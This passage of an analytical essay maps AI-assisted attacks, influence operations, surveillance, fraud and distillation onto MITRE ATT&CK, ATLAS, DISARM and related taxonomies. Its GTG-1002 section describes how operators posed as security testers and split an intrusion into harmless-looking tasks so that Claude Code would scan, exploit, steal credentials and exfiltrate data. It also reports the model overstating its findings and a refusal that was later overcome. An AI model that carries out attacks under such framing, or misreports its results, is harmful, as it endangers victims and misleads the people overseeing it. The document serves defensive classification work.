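Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary argues that observers often mistake changes in what they can see for changes in what attackers do. In a talk at MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, he said that attackers have mostly relied on the same small set of techniques for years. The study's findings partly fit this, since the most common techniques hardly changed over the year.

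The data also leave out everyone who used another company's model. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it, so the data probably understate what they do. Cardiet and colleagues expect more attackers to run open models on their own machines, where no provider can watch them. If the most careful attackers leave Claude, Anthropic's figures could show falling risk while the real risk rises.

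Mishcon de Reya is less careful about phishing, taking the 8.6% fall as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses of AI. But phishing was still the most common kind of AI-assisted initial access in Verizon's analysis.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The highest-scoring actor was GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

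The operators connected Claude Code to mostly open-source hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a model operate other software. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

A person first chose a target. In one example, Claude then scanned the target's systems, found a weakness, and wrote and tested code to exploit it. After a human operator approved the attack, Claude broke in and began exploring the network. Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human for two to ten minutes. Operators also had to approve the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and they made the final decisions about what data to take.

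Guru and colleagues describe an intrusion in which Claude used a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud. It collected keys and access tokens there and used them to reach other systems. It then compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and a human directed the final download.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern, number and speed of the requests, which reached several per second. The estimate leaves out any research, planning or checking that the operators did outside Claude, because Anthropic could not see it, so their real share may have been larger. They probably had a good deal to check, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. An agent's own report is therefore not enough to confirm that a technique succeeded.

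The campaign report drew criticism soon after it appeared. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. His accusation is about motive and does not show that any particular finding is wrong. Another critic complained that Anthropic had devoted the report to showing how useful its AI was for intrusions. The report lacks IP addresses, web domains and other indicators that defenders could have looked for in their own networks, so its account is hard for outsiders to check.

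Evidence of similar attacks has since come from Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises defenders on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and other agent-based security-testing frameworks. This makes the general pattern much harder to dismiss, though it doesn't confirm the details of GTG-1002.

### Is orchestration missing from ATT&CK?

GTG-1002 scored 100 on ARiES, but its ATT&CK profile looked fairly ordinary. Anthropic counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as for dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than for several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. Its operators had built a system in which an AI agent linked many steps of the attack and decided what to do next with little human direction.

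The case clearly shows that counting techniques is a poor way to judge danger. It is weaker evidence that orchestration explains the score, because ARiES's published components do not include orchestration. The closest component is the interface, and 80% of the accounts involved Claude Code. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would presumably have scored very highly for threat and impact even if people had typed every command.

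MITRE has mapped the same campaign. Its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. None are under lateral movement, the tactic that Anthropic considers the strongest marker of a dangerous account, although the entry's description mentions it. The list omits three techniques that Guru and colleagues include: remote login through SSH, exploitation of remote services and the archiving of stolen data. MITRE worked from public reports, while Anthropic had the original logs, which may explain the differences.

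MITRE's page mentions orchestration only in the name and the running text. Guru and colleagues identify three kinds of behaviour that had no ATT&CK number: an AI agent running an entire attack chain, deciding in real time where to go next, and carrying out steps without human intervention. They propose new "cross-cutting categories" for behaviour that connects several techniques. Anthropic was discussing such changes with MITRE in June 2026, and version 20 of ATT&CK has since added some techniques that involve AI.

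Orchestration makes more sense as a cross-cutting category than as one more technique. An ATT&CK technique describes a step, such as scanning a network, while orchestration covers who chooses the steps and how they follow from one another. Adding "orchestration" to GTG-1002's list as a 31st technique would not show that Claude chose its own path through the network but needed approval to use stolen passwords. Analysts would need to attach that information to the individual steps, or to the links between them.

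Network defenders may have limited use for the new categories. Cardiet and colleagues point out that an account that logs in from the wrong place and reaches an unfamiliar service looks the same whether a person or a model controls it. A victim might suspect an agent from the speed of the activity, but could seldom tell which decisions a human had approved. AI developers often can, so most of the evidence for these categories would have to come from them.

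## Have MITRE's frameworks been extended to cover attackers' use of AI?

MITRE has only partly extended ATT&CK to cover attackers' use of AI. An older entry covers obtaining an AI tool. Entries from 2026 cover some of what attackers do with these tools, as well as some attacks on other people's AI systems. None of the entries seems to cover orchestration. ATLAS fills little of the gap because it is mainly about attacks on AI.

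### Obtaining an AI tool

Technique T1588.007, Artificial Intelligence, is a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities, which covers acquiring tools for an attack. It belongs to the tactic for building up resources beforehand. A hacker who signs up for a chatbot to help with phishing emails is using this technique.

The label for obtaining AI gives a security firm new information about a group, but it is uninformative for an AI developer because everyone the developer bans has had access to its model. Guru and colleagues could have applied the label to all 832 accounts in their study, so it would not have helped them tell the accounts apart. The label also applies to both a paying subscriber and someone like GTG-50029, who used stolen API keys, although an analyst could add a separate technique for the theft.

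When MITRE released version 18 in October 2025, it was still unclear how to record what attackers did with AI once they had it. That release dealt mostly with how the catalogue describes detection. Analysts could list T1588.007 next to the technique that AI had helped with, such as phishing, but listing both in a group's profile does not show that they were connected. The group might have used AI for its malware and written the emails by hand.

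### T1682: asking an AI service for help

Version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, added an entry numbered T1682. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) defines it as querying publicly accessible AI services, such as large language models, "to support targeting and operations". An attacker might use a chatbot to choose targets, learn about an organisation's structure or technologies, find contact details, or study business relationships to invent a believable pretext. The definition also covers gathering sensitive information about people for extortion or coercion. The entry falls under Reconnaissance, the tactic for collecting information before an attack.

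MITRE gives two groups as examples. APT42, an Iranian group, used language models to find official email addresses for its target lists and to research potential business partners. Kimsuky used them to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts to target with spearphishing (phishing tailored to the recipient).

The APT42 example comes from a Google report of February 2026 and the Kimsuky example from a Microsoft report of February 2024. Both companies sell access to AI models and track hackers, which put them in a good position to notice this behaviour. The Kimsuky report is more than two years older than MITRE's entry for the technique. A technique's creation date therefore shows when MITRE catalogued the behaviour, and attackers may have started much earlier.

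A query of this kind is weak evidence of an attack. Students, journalists and sales staff also ask which experts work on North Korea, and many of them want the experts' email addresses. T1682's definition depends on the query supporting an attacker's operations, so an analyst must already have some reason to think the user is an attacker. Older reconnaissance techniques, such as searching open websites, have the same problem, but an AI developer would be applying T1682 to its own customers. The technique is useful for describing what a suspected threat actor did, but it is a poor way to identify one.

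Its definition is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers the analysis of publicly available information, so it leaves out someone who uploads stolen documents and asks a model to find the passwords in them. It also leaves out an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer, because that attacker is not querying a public service.

T1682 overlaps with entries that describe the information an attacker wants. If a user asks Claude for the names and duties of a company's managers, an analyst could record both T1682 and T1591, Gather Victim Org Information. Recording both is reasonable, because T1682 identifies the source of the information and T1591 identifies its content. But it adds a technique to the account even though the user did nothing different. For this reason alone, a repeat of the study with version 19 might find that the typical account had more than 16 techniques.

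### What the target misses and the developer sees

MITRE warns that much of the activity in T1682 takes place outside the target's view. Its only advice in *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) is to look at related stages, such as the attacker's first entry into the network. MITRE also notes that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, because it happens outside an organisation's defences.

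Both points apply to the target but much less to the AI developer, which has the query, the reply and the rest of the conversation. The developer can close the account or have the model refuse. In a case like Kimsuky's, it might see the user compile a list of think tanks and then draft the emails, while the think tanks would see only the emails.

An entry for both audiences would need separate detection advice for AI developers. They could, for example, look for accounts that move from collecting officials' contact details to writing messages in someone else's name. This would miss attackers who split the work between two companies' models, and it would flag some human assistants who legitimately write on behalf of their employers, so a person would have to review the matches.

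An AI developer's evidence gets into ATT&CK only if someone publishes it. Both examples under T1682 are state-backed groups that MITRE already tracked. An actor that only an AI developer has seen would need a group or campaign entry before MITRE could list it as an example.

### T1683: making content

Version 19 also introduced T1683, Generate Content. The definitions appear in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from a research centre within MITRE. The technique covers material that attackers create to invent personas, impersonate people or support social engineering, fraud or influence activities. It has two narrower entries:

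- *Written Content* includes phishing messages, false job advertisements, forged employment credentials, decoy documents and posts for invented people on social media.
- *Audio-Visual Content* includes synthetic voices, fake profile photos and identity documents, and video altered during a live call.

Unlike T1682, this technique does not require AI. Attackers may write the material themselves, pay someone else or use a model. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE classifies behaviour rather than tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. A forged job advertisement therefore belongs under the same technique whether a person or a model wrote it. T1682 is an exception because its definition includes the AI service.

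The principle is sound for a victim, who has to deal with the same advertisement either way and often can't tell how the attacker made it. For an AI developer, it leaves out what the developer knows best, which is AI's role in the attack. Counting the groups under T1683 doesn't show how many used AI, and adding T1588.007 to their profiles would not show which material came from a model. Adding a field for AI's role to each recorded use of a technique would keep this information without requiring an AI version of every catalogue entry.

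T1683 excludes malicious code, for which MITRE refers readers to the older entries on developing and obtaining capabilities. As a result, malware development, one of the most common activities in the study, still has no entry for recording whether AI wrote the code.

### The additions in version 20

The release notes for version 20, which MITRE published on 13 October 2026, mention new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's copy of the catalogue, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks nine new techniques and sub-techniques in the part for corporate networks. They include Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code. Another is Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), under Stealth. Judging by its name, it is about avoiding automated checks and may have little to do with AI.

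A Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, lists two more, one for taking data out through AI agents and one for stealing app-specific passwords, which attackers can use to get around multi-factor authentication.

Prompt injection means feeding a model instructions that make it act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. ATLAS already had entries for both kinds, and its definitions help explain the new names. In a *Direct* injection, the attacker enters the instructions as a user, either to gain a foothold in a system or to misuse the model, for example to generate harmful content. In an *Indirect* injection, the attacker puts them in material the model will read, such as a website or database. The ATT&CK versions may differ in detail, but ATT&CK lists both under Execution, which suggests that MITRE sees an injected prompt as a command that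 the victim's system carries out.

The indirect injection label is fairly easy to apply. It fits the actor in Anthropic's report who planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's testing system and obtained API keys from it.

Direct injection is harder to classify. ATLAS's wording could cover both the GTG-1002 operators, who persuaded Claude that they were testing defences for legitimate security firms, and a customer who tricks a bank's support chatbot into revealing other people's records. The bank is the victim of the injection, while GTG-1002's victims were organisations whose own AI systems the attackers may never have touched. If analysts used T1699 for both, its totals would combine misuse of a model with attacks on one.

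| ATT&CK entry | Version | What it covers | Whose AI is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | In place by 18 | Getting access to an AI tool | The attacker's |
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | 19 | Researching targets with an AI service | The attacker's |
| Generate Content (T1683) | 19 | Making deceptive text, sound or images, with or without AI | The attacker's, if any |
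| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | 20 | Hiding instructions in material a model reads | The victim's |
| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | 20 | Entering hostile instructions as a user | The victim's, or possibly the model the attacker is misusing |
| Taking data out through AI agents | 20 | Removing data from a victim | Probably the victim's |

### Does version 20 cover orchestration?

Removing data through AI agents comes closest. The agent could be the attacker's own or a victim's that the attacker has taken over. The second is more likely, because the entry was added alongside prompt injection. Either way, it describes a single step, whereas Anthropic considered the linking of steps distinctive about GTG-1002.

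MITRE's notes for version 20 list the same kinds of entry as those for version 19, including techniques, software, groups and campaigns. They list nothing like the cross-cutting categories that Anthropic had proposed. MITRE did add a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, but, as with GTG-1002, a campaign entry can describe orchestration only in its text.

MITRE may have good reasons to wait. Few public reports show in detail which decisions an agent made, and a category based on one or two well-documented campaigns might fit later ones badly. But while MITRE waits, AI developers will invent their own terms for orchestration, which MITRE would later have to reconcile.

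### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) looks much like ATT&CK, with tactics, techniques and advice on defence. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of methods for "targeting AI-enabled systems".

The definitions in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the machine-readable edition from July, support this. Of its 16 tactics, 14 correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and MITRE has reworded most of those for AI. Collection, for instance, covers gathering models, datasets and related material, and Defense Evasion covers avoiding security software that uses AI. The two tactics without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which includes corrupting the target model or training a substitute to practise on. Only the definitions of Privilege Escalation and Credential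 Access do not mention AI.

Asking Claude for ordinary password-stealing malware would not fit here, because the malware's target need not involve AI. Distillation fits better because the AI developer is the victim.

A few ATLAS techniques describe attackers using AI against other targets. AML.T0102, Generate Malicious Commands, covers an attacker who uses a language model to turn plain-language instructions into commands, possibly during an attack. This is closer to orchestration than anything in T1682 or T1683. But it covers only how the commands are written, so it would apply equally to an agent that planned its own route through a network and to a program that followed a fixed plan and used a model to write each command.

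The direct injection entry also covers misusing a model to generate harmful content. Entries like these make ATLAS a possible place for terms about AI misuse, but they fit poorly with tactics in which the AI system is the target.

ATLAS also labels each technique by maturity, with values such as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized". These labels describe how well established a technique is in general. They can't replace a field that shows how far one actor got, because that actor may only have asked about a technique that others have used for years.

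ATLAS seems to have no group profiles. It records incidents as case studies, and Cunningham and Dotter report that a recent project added more than 20 of them and at least 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A developer could contribute an incident, but ATLAS, unlike ATT&CK, would not give the actor a lasting number for grouping later incidents. ATLAS is easier to update, since MITRE now releases a new version every month, compared with roughly every six months for ATT&CK.

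### What revision does to old mappings

Each new version makes existing mappings slightly out of date. Version 19, for example, split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Positive Technologies explains that Stealth covers attackers who hide while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers those who disable or disrupt the tools.

MITRE also revoked T1562, Impair Defenses. It merged the main entry and two of its sub-techniques, T1562.001 and T1562.006, into a new technique, T1685, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers. A single record is simple to update, but totals are harder. If a study found T1562.001 in 100 accounts and T1562.006 in 40, the number of accounts with T1685 could be anywhere from 100 to 140, depending on how many had both. A reader with only the published totals could not calculate the new one.

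The figures for the split have the same problem. In Guru and colleagues' study, 84.4% of accounts involved some form of defence evasion, 64.7% disguised files or code, and 54.9% disabled or weakened security software. MITRE now puts disguising code under Stealth and disabling security software under Defense Impairment. At least 35.2% of the accounts (64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4), or about 293, must have done both, so the shares for the two new tactics will add up to far more than the old 84.4%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

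Converting some old records requires rechecking the evidence. T1211 used to cover exploiting a software weakness to evade defences of any kind. It is now called Exploitation for Stealth, and T1687 covers exploitation that impairs defences. An old record labelled only "T1211" could belong under either.

A reused number can cause less obvious errors. MITRE reassigned TA0005, the number for Defense Evasion, to Stealth. Software that reads only the number would classify an old case of someone switching off antivirus software as Stealth, the opposite of what the new definition means. Three months after the split, the July edition of MITRE's own ATLAS catalogue still linked its Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005.

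MITRE published a conversion table in two machine-readable formats to help with the change. Most techniques kept their numbers and changed only their tactic, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, so many users have only modest work to do. Because work based on one release soon becomes outdated, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Sync* provides tools for moving projects to newer versions.

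AI developers can reduce the damage by recording the ATT&CK version with every mapping and keeping a description of what the user did. Anthropic could match its existing account summaries to version 20 and publish the new results alongside the old ones. That would also show how many of the 832 accounts fit the new AI entries.

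## How can misuse that involves no intrusion be described?

Of the seven harm areas in Anthropic's September 2026 report, only cyber operations mainly involve breaking into computer networks. ATT&CK has few terms for the other six. Researchers who study influence operations (coordinated and usually deceptive efforts to shape what a public believes or does) have their own frameworks, which describe an operation's methods and reach fairly well. However, most of these frameworks don't list actor types, and they only partly cover surveillance, fraud and distillation.

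### Actors, behaviour and content

The simplest framework, from François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), divides online deception into manipulative actors, who knowingly deceive and hide who they are; deceptive behaviour, which makes a few people look like many; and harmful content.

One campaign can involve all three. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated fake accounts. The company said it acted on their behaviour, not their posts, but later analysis also found hate speech and doctored photos of politicians.

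François's division does not list types of actor, so it is more useful for sorting evidence than for classifying actors. An AI developer usually knows most about the content, because its model wrote or edited it, and may also see a user planning deceptive behaviour. The developer tends to know least about distribution, which Alexandre Alaphilippe has proposed adding as a "D", according to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) considers covertness as well as content, actors and processes. This helps to describe state media, whose ownership may be public even when they disguise where a story came from.

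### DISARM

DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) is the closest counterpart to ATT&CK for influence operations. It divides an operation into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. Each phase contains tactics, and each tactic contains techniques. Version 1.6.1 has 16 tactics.

DISARM Red lists what producers of disinformation do, and DISARM Blue lists what defenders can do about it. DISARM-STIX lets organisations exchange this information using the same standards as network defenders, according to DISARM. It also covers narratives, for which standard STIX has no object.

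DISARM draws on both historical and hypothetical techniques, according to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*. ATT&CK relies on public reports of real attacks, so a DISARM entry is weaker evidence than an ATT&CK entry that anyone has used the technique.

Where possible, each newer DISARM technique covers a single claim. An analyst who finds an invented journalist on social media records Journalist Persona (T0097.102) to show that the account is presented as a journalist's, and Fabricated Persona (T0143.002) to show that the journalist is invented. DISARM separates the two because outside researchers often can't check whether a persona is real. An AI developer may have seen the user invent the journalist, in which case it can record both.

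These persona entries are not actor types, although some have similar names. For example, Russian military intelligence ran a persona called Guccifer 2.0, which posed as a lone hacker. "Hacktivist Persona" might suit that account, but "hacktivist" would be the wrong label for the actor, which was an intelligence service.

### Meta's kill chain

A kill chain is the series of steps in an attack, which defenders can try to interrupt at any point. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, describe one they developed at Meta, the Online Operations Kill Chain. It has ten steps:

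1. Acquiring assets, such as accounts, web domains or offices
2. Disguising assets
3. Gathering information
4. Coordinating and planning
5. Testing platforms' defences
6. Evading detection
7. Indiscriminate engagement (posting without trying to reach anyone in particular)
8. Targeted engagement
9. Compromising assets (taking over other people's accounts or information)
10. Enabling longevity (surviving takedowns)

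Few operations go through every step of the chain. It covers spies, scammers and propagandists because they all need accounts and most need a disguise. It includes only behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, so it leaves out strategic goals. It also has no list of actor types, though analysts can add details such as a country of origin.

The chain has no step for making content, which is a problem for an AI developer. Several of the influence operations that Anthropic reported used Claude mainly to write and rewrite articles. DISARM Red is better suited to describing this work.

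Nimmo and Hutchins count an operation as new only if it has changed most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. Under this rule, a propagandist who returned after a ban with new accounts but the same methods would not count as a second case.

### The Breakout Scale

DISARM and Meta's chain describe how an operation works, while the Breakout Scale measures how far it has spread. *Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) classes DISARM as a framework for a campaign's life cycle and the Breakout Scale as one for impact. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories, which Anthropic applied to eight of its nine influence cases.

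| Category | Definition | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan campaign |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The French agency, the Istanbul company and the exiled Iranian opposition |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms | The Iranian propaganda institutions, the Bangladeshi operator and the UAE operation |
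| Four | Mainstream media amplify the operation | The Russian operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it | None |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

The lower categories depend on how many platforms and communities an operation reaches, and a developer may have good evidence only about the platforms. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operator in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. This seems closer to Category Two by Nimmo's definition, and Anthropic did use Category Two for the exiled Iranian opposition's operation, which was also on several platforms.

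Category Six combines reach with content, since a call for violence is enough to put an operation there even if hardly anyone sees it.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but has limits for those that don't. The UAE operation, for example, wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where a small audience of diplomats may matter more than thousands of views. The paper proposes a framework that also covers people's individual conversations with AI, how well an operator has integrated into a community, and the information inside the models.

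Even a high Breakout rating would not show that anyone had changed their mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that measuring influence requires comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. AI developers will rarely have such evidence, so it's safer to treat the rating as a measure of exposure.

### How the EU's diplomatic service uses DISARM and STIX

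The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, tracks what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). EEAS (2026) covers 540 incidents from 2025 that involved 10,500 websites and social media channels. The EEAS encoded every incident in STIX.

Julian (2024), writing for the SAUFEX project, reports that the service uses DISARM to record behaviour and stores its data in OpenCTI, a threat intelligence platform. The service also worked with the EU's cybersecurity agency on ENISA's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity*, which covers both DISARM and ATT&CK in its analysis of incidents.

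EEAS separates activity from actors much as STIX does. Its "information manipulation set", which is nearly the same idea as a STIX intrusion set, is a collection of behaviour, tools and resources that analysts presume to come from one threat actor, even if they cannot identify it. The concept is useful because most incidents lack a firm attribution to a major state. EEAS attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China, which leaves about 350 attributed to neither.

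The actor types in its records are broad. Julian lists state, non-state and proxy. EEAS's *Exposing the architecture of FIMI operations* adds a finer scale for the channels that spread the material:

- *Official* channels belong to the state.
- *State-controlled* outlets are openly under its control.
- *State-linked* channels hide their connection.
- *State-aligned* channels act in the state's interest, but analysts can't establish a direct link.

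AI developers could use this scale instead of undefined phrases such as "state-nexus", but they would have to adapt it because one person can work for several channels. In GTG-24015, for instance, a contractor wrote for Sputnik en Español, which is openly Russian, and also supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel.

The service covers only foreign interference. The Kenyan and Bangladeshi campaigns were apparently domestic, so they would fall outside its remit even if the operators had used the same methods as a foreign state.

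### State media and a state-directed radio station

In GTG-04001, a Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to run the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. The research project All Eyes on Wagner reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, a Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

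The user had Claude write scripts, posts, and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also wrote criteria for scoring staff articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep. The user separately tracked opposition politicians and forged government documents.

The STIX type "nation-state" fits this actor because Anthropic found that the Russian state directed the operation. The station is harder to describe. DISARM's "News Outlet Persona" is suitable, but "Fabricated Persona" would be odd for a station that really broadcasts, and "Authentic Persona" would leave out its hidden sponsor. Neither DISARM nor Meta's chain has an obvious entry for firing disloyal staff, though Meta's "coordinating and planning" comes close.

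The Category Four rating also raises the question of who owned the station. If Wagner set it up, its broadcasts were the operation's own output, not evidence that independent media had picked up the story. Local news outlets also carried the material, which supports the rating better. The exiled Iranian opposition had its own television and radio, but Anthropic rated that operation Category Two, so it apparently gave the operators' own broadcasts less weight in that case.

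The people involved in GTG-24015 worked more openly for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and an employee of another outlet wrote captions and scripts for live broadcasts. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and some to text that went on air. Anthropic gave the case no Breakout rating and did not explain why. The scale may be a poor fit, since the material was intended for established media from the start.

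"Nation-state" arguably covers these people, but it puts a caption writer in the same category as a military hacker. Working for state media isn't enough to make someone a threat actor. When Twitter banned advertising by state-controlled media in 2019, François expected Twitter to have trouble distinguishing those outlets from independent broadcasters that also receive public money. The behaviour in GTG-24015 is better evidence, such as passing a claim through several outlets so that it looked independently confirmed.

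### Influence contractors

LKM Company, the French advertising agency, ran GTG-54002. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on its fake news sites, promoted them through matching X accounts, and used more than 250 other accounts to comment. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it found no spread beyond the network.

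DISARM describes these methods well, with entries for news outlet personas, journalist personas and AI-generated profile pictures. In Meta's chain, the commenting would probably count as indiscriminate engagement, because the agency's accounts were promoting its own posts. Tailoring the articles to national audiences is not enough for targeted engagement, which also requires some way of getting them in front of those audiences.

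The agency itself is much harder to classify. The label "nation-state" covers people who work for a government or at its direction. Anthropic saw signs that the agency's work might serve customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but found no evidence that any government had directed it. Even if one customer turned out to be a government, the label would describe that customer rather than the agency, which changed political sides depending on who was paying.

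"Criminal" doesn't fit an advertising agency either, because STIX uses it for an individual or a very small or informal group. "Crime-syndicate" would imply a large criminal enterprise, but this kind of work may not be illegal. The European External Action Service (EEAS) describes foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as "mostly non-illegal".

Influence work can also be hard to separate from ordinary marketing. The Kenyan actor used the same template to produce fake grassroots posts about politicians and promotional posts for retail brands. A label for such actors should therefore name the business and the service it sold, without assuming a government client or a crime.

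The closest match for influence contractors is "private-sector", the draft STIX type for sellers of attack tools and services, if OASIS makes clear that covert influence counts as such a service. A separate field for the type of service would then distinguish these contractors from spyware sellers.

### Surveillance by states and vendors

GTG-14021 covers three cases linked to Chinese police and security bodies. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports. Claude at first refused, but later helped, a police academy student who wanted to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or closely monitoring them. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

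The label "nation-state" fits the police unit and the bureau, but their activity is harder to describe. ATT&CK treats collecting information about people as reconnaissance before an attack. But for these users, the report on a person was the intended result, and the next step might be a summons or an arrest.

Meta's chain has a step for gathering information, and Nimmo and Hutchins define harm broadly enough to include silencing people or putting them at physical risk. EEAS has a more specific term, "transnational information suppression", which includes surveillance that leads people to censor themselves. This term fits the monitoring of dissidents abroad, but it fits the ten citizens less well because its definition is about shaping global narratives, while they might complain to their own government. None of these vocabularies has a term for what the authorities planned to do to each person,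 though that may be the most important fact in the record.

GTG-54009 was a commercial platform that Anthropic connected to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The user had Claude process social media posts in batches of about 25 and sort people in Iran and the Gulf by location, political leaning and demographic group. The platform also produced Arabic briefings that looked like official government reports.

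The "private-sector" type fits S2T better than it fits the French agency, since it covers spyware sellers. But the activity Anthropic observed was analysis of social media posts, not hacking into phones, so the fit depends on what counts as an attack tool.

A record of this case also has to separate the techniques the company advertised from those it was observed using. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories found a brochure that described using fake accounts to enter private chat groups, then phishing and breaking into devices. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later steps on real targets.

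S2T's case also overlaps with influence operations. The user created more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, and the briefings recommended counternarratives. An analyst could use DISARM to describe the accounts, but would need something else to describe the profiling.

### Fraud

GTG-15001 was a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and do other things that Claude couldn't.

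An analyst could combine DISARM's "Romantic Suitor Persona" (T0097.109) with "Fabricated Persona". Meta's "evading detection" covers a feature that the studio activated only while an app store was reviewing the app. ATT&CK's newer technique for generating content also mentions fraud.

These entries describe how the studio deceived users but not how it stole their money. Users bought coins to keep chatting, whereas in many romance scams the scammer persuades the victim to send money directly. A useful record would state how the studio made its money, how many people paid and how much they lost. A Breakout rating would be nearly meaningless, because nobody expects a private chat to spread.

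The actor types are again a poor match. The studio was a business with employees, so it was not a small or informal group. "Crime-syndicate" might fit, but it doesn't convey that the studio appeared to be an ordinary app company. The paid workers, who tapped on replies that an AI model had suggested, are also hard to classify, because whether they count as threat actors depends partly on how much they knew about the scheme.

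Anthropic also found that the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and that no single exchange showed signs of the deception. The label "fraud" therefore has to apply to the whole operation, including its advertising and payment system.

STIX can represent cases like this as well as influence operations. EDMO BELUX's *OpenCTI-coded case studies of FIMI campaigns targeting Belgium and Luxembourg* covers Facebook impersonation scams alongside a Chinese media network and pro-Russian disinformation on Telegram.

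### Illicit distillation

Alibaba's operators, labeled GTG-16005, are easier to classify. They added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the campaign's peak, they sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

The STIX type "competitor" fits because Alibaba is a business rival of the victim, the AI developer. The motivation fits "organizational-gain". The techniques fit best in ATLAS because the target is an AI system.

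The record needs a separate entry for each method, because the label "competitor" does not show how a rival obtained the outputs. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that sold access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure, which is different from copying Claude's outputs.

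It also needs to show that the collection was unauthorised. Researchers routinely use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, so the technique alone is not evidence of misuse.

Measures of scale need a time period. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek over 14 days, about a twelfth of Alibaba's total. If Alibaba's figure covers three full months, Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 0.9 million, which makes Alibaba's campaign roughly twice as intense.

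### The closest vocabulary for each activity

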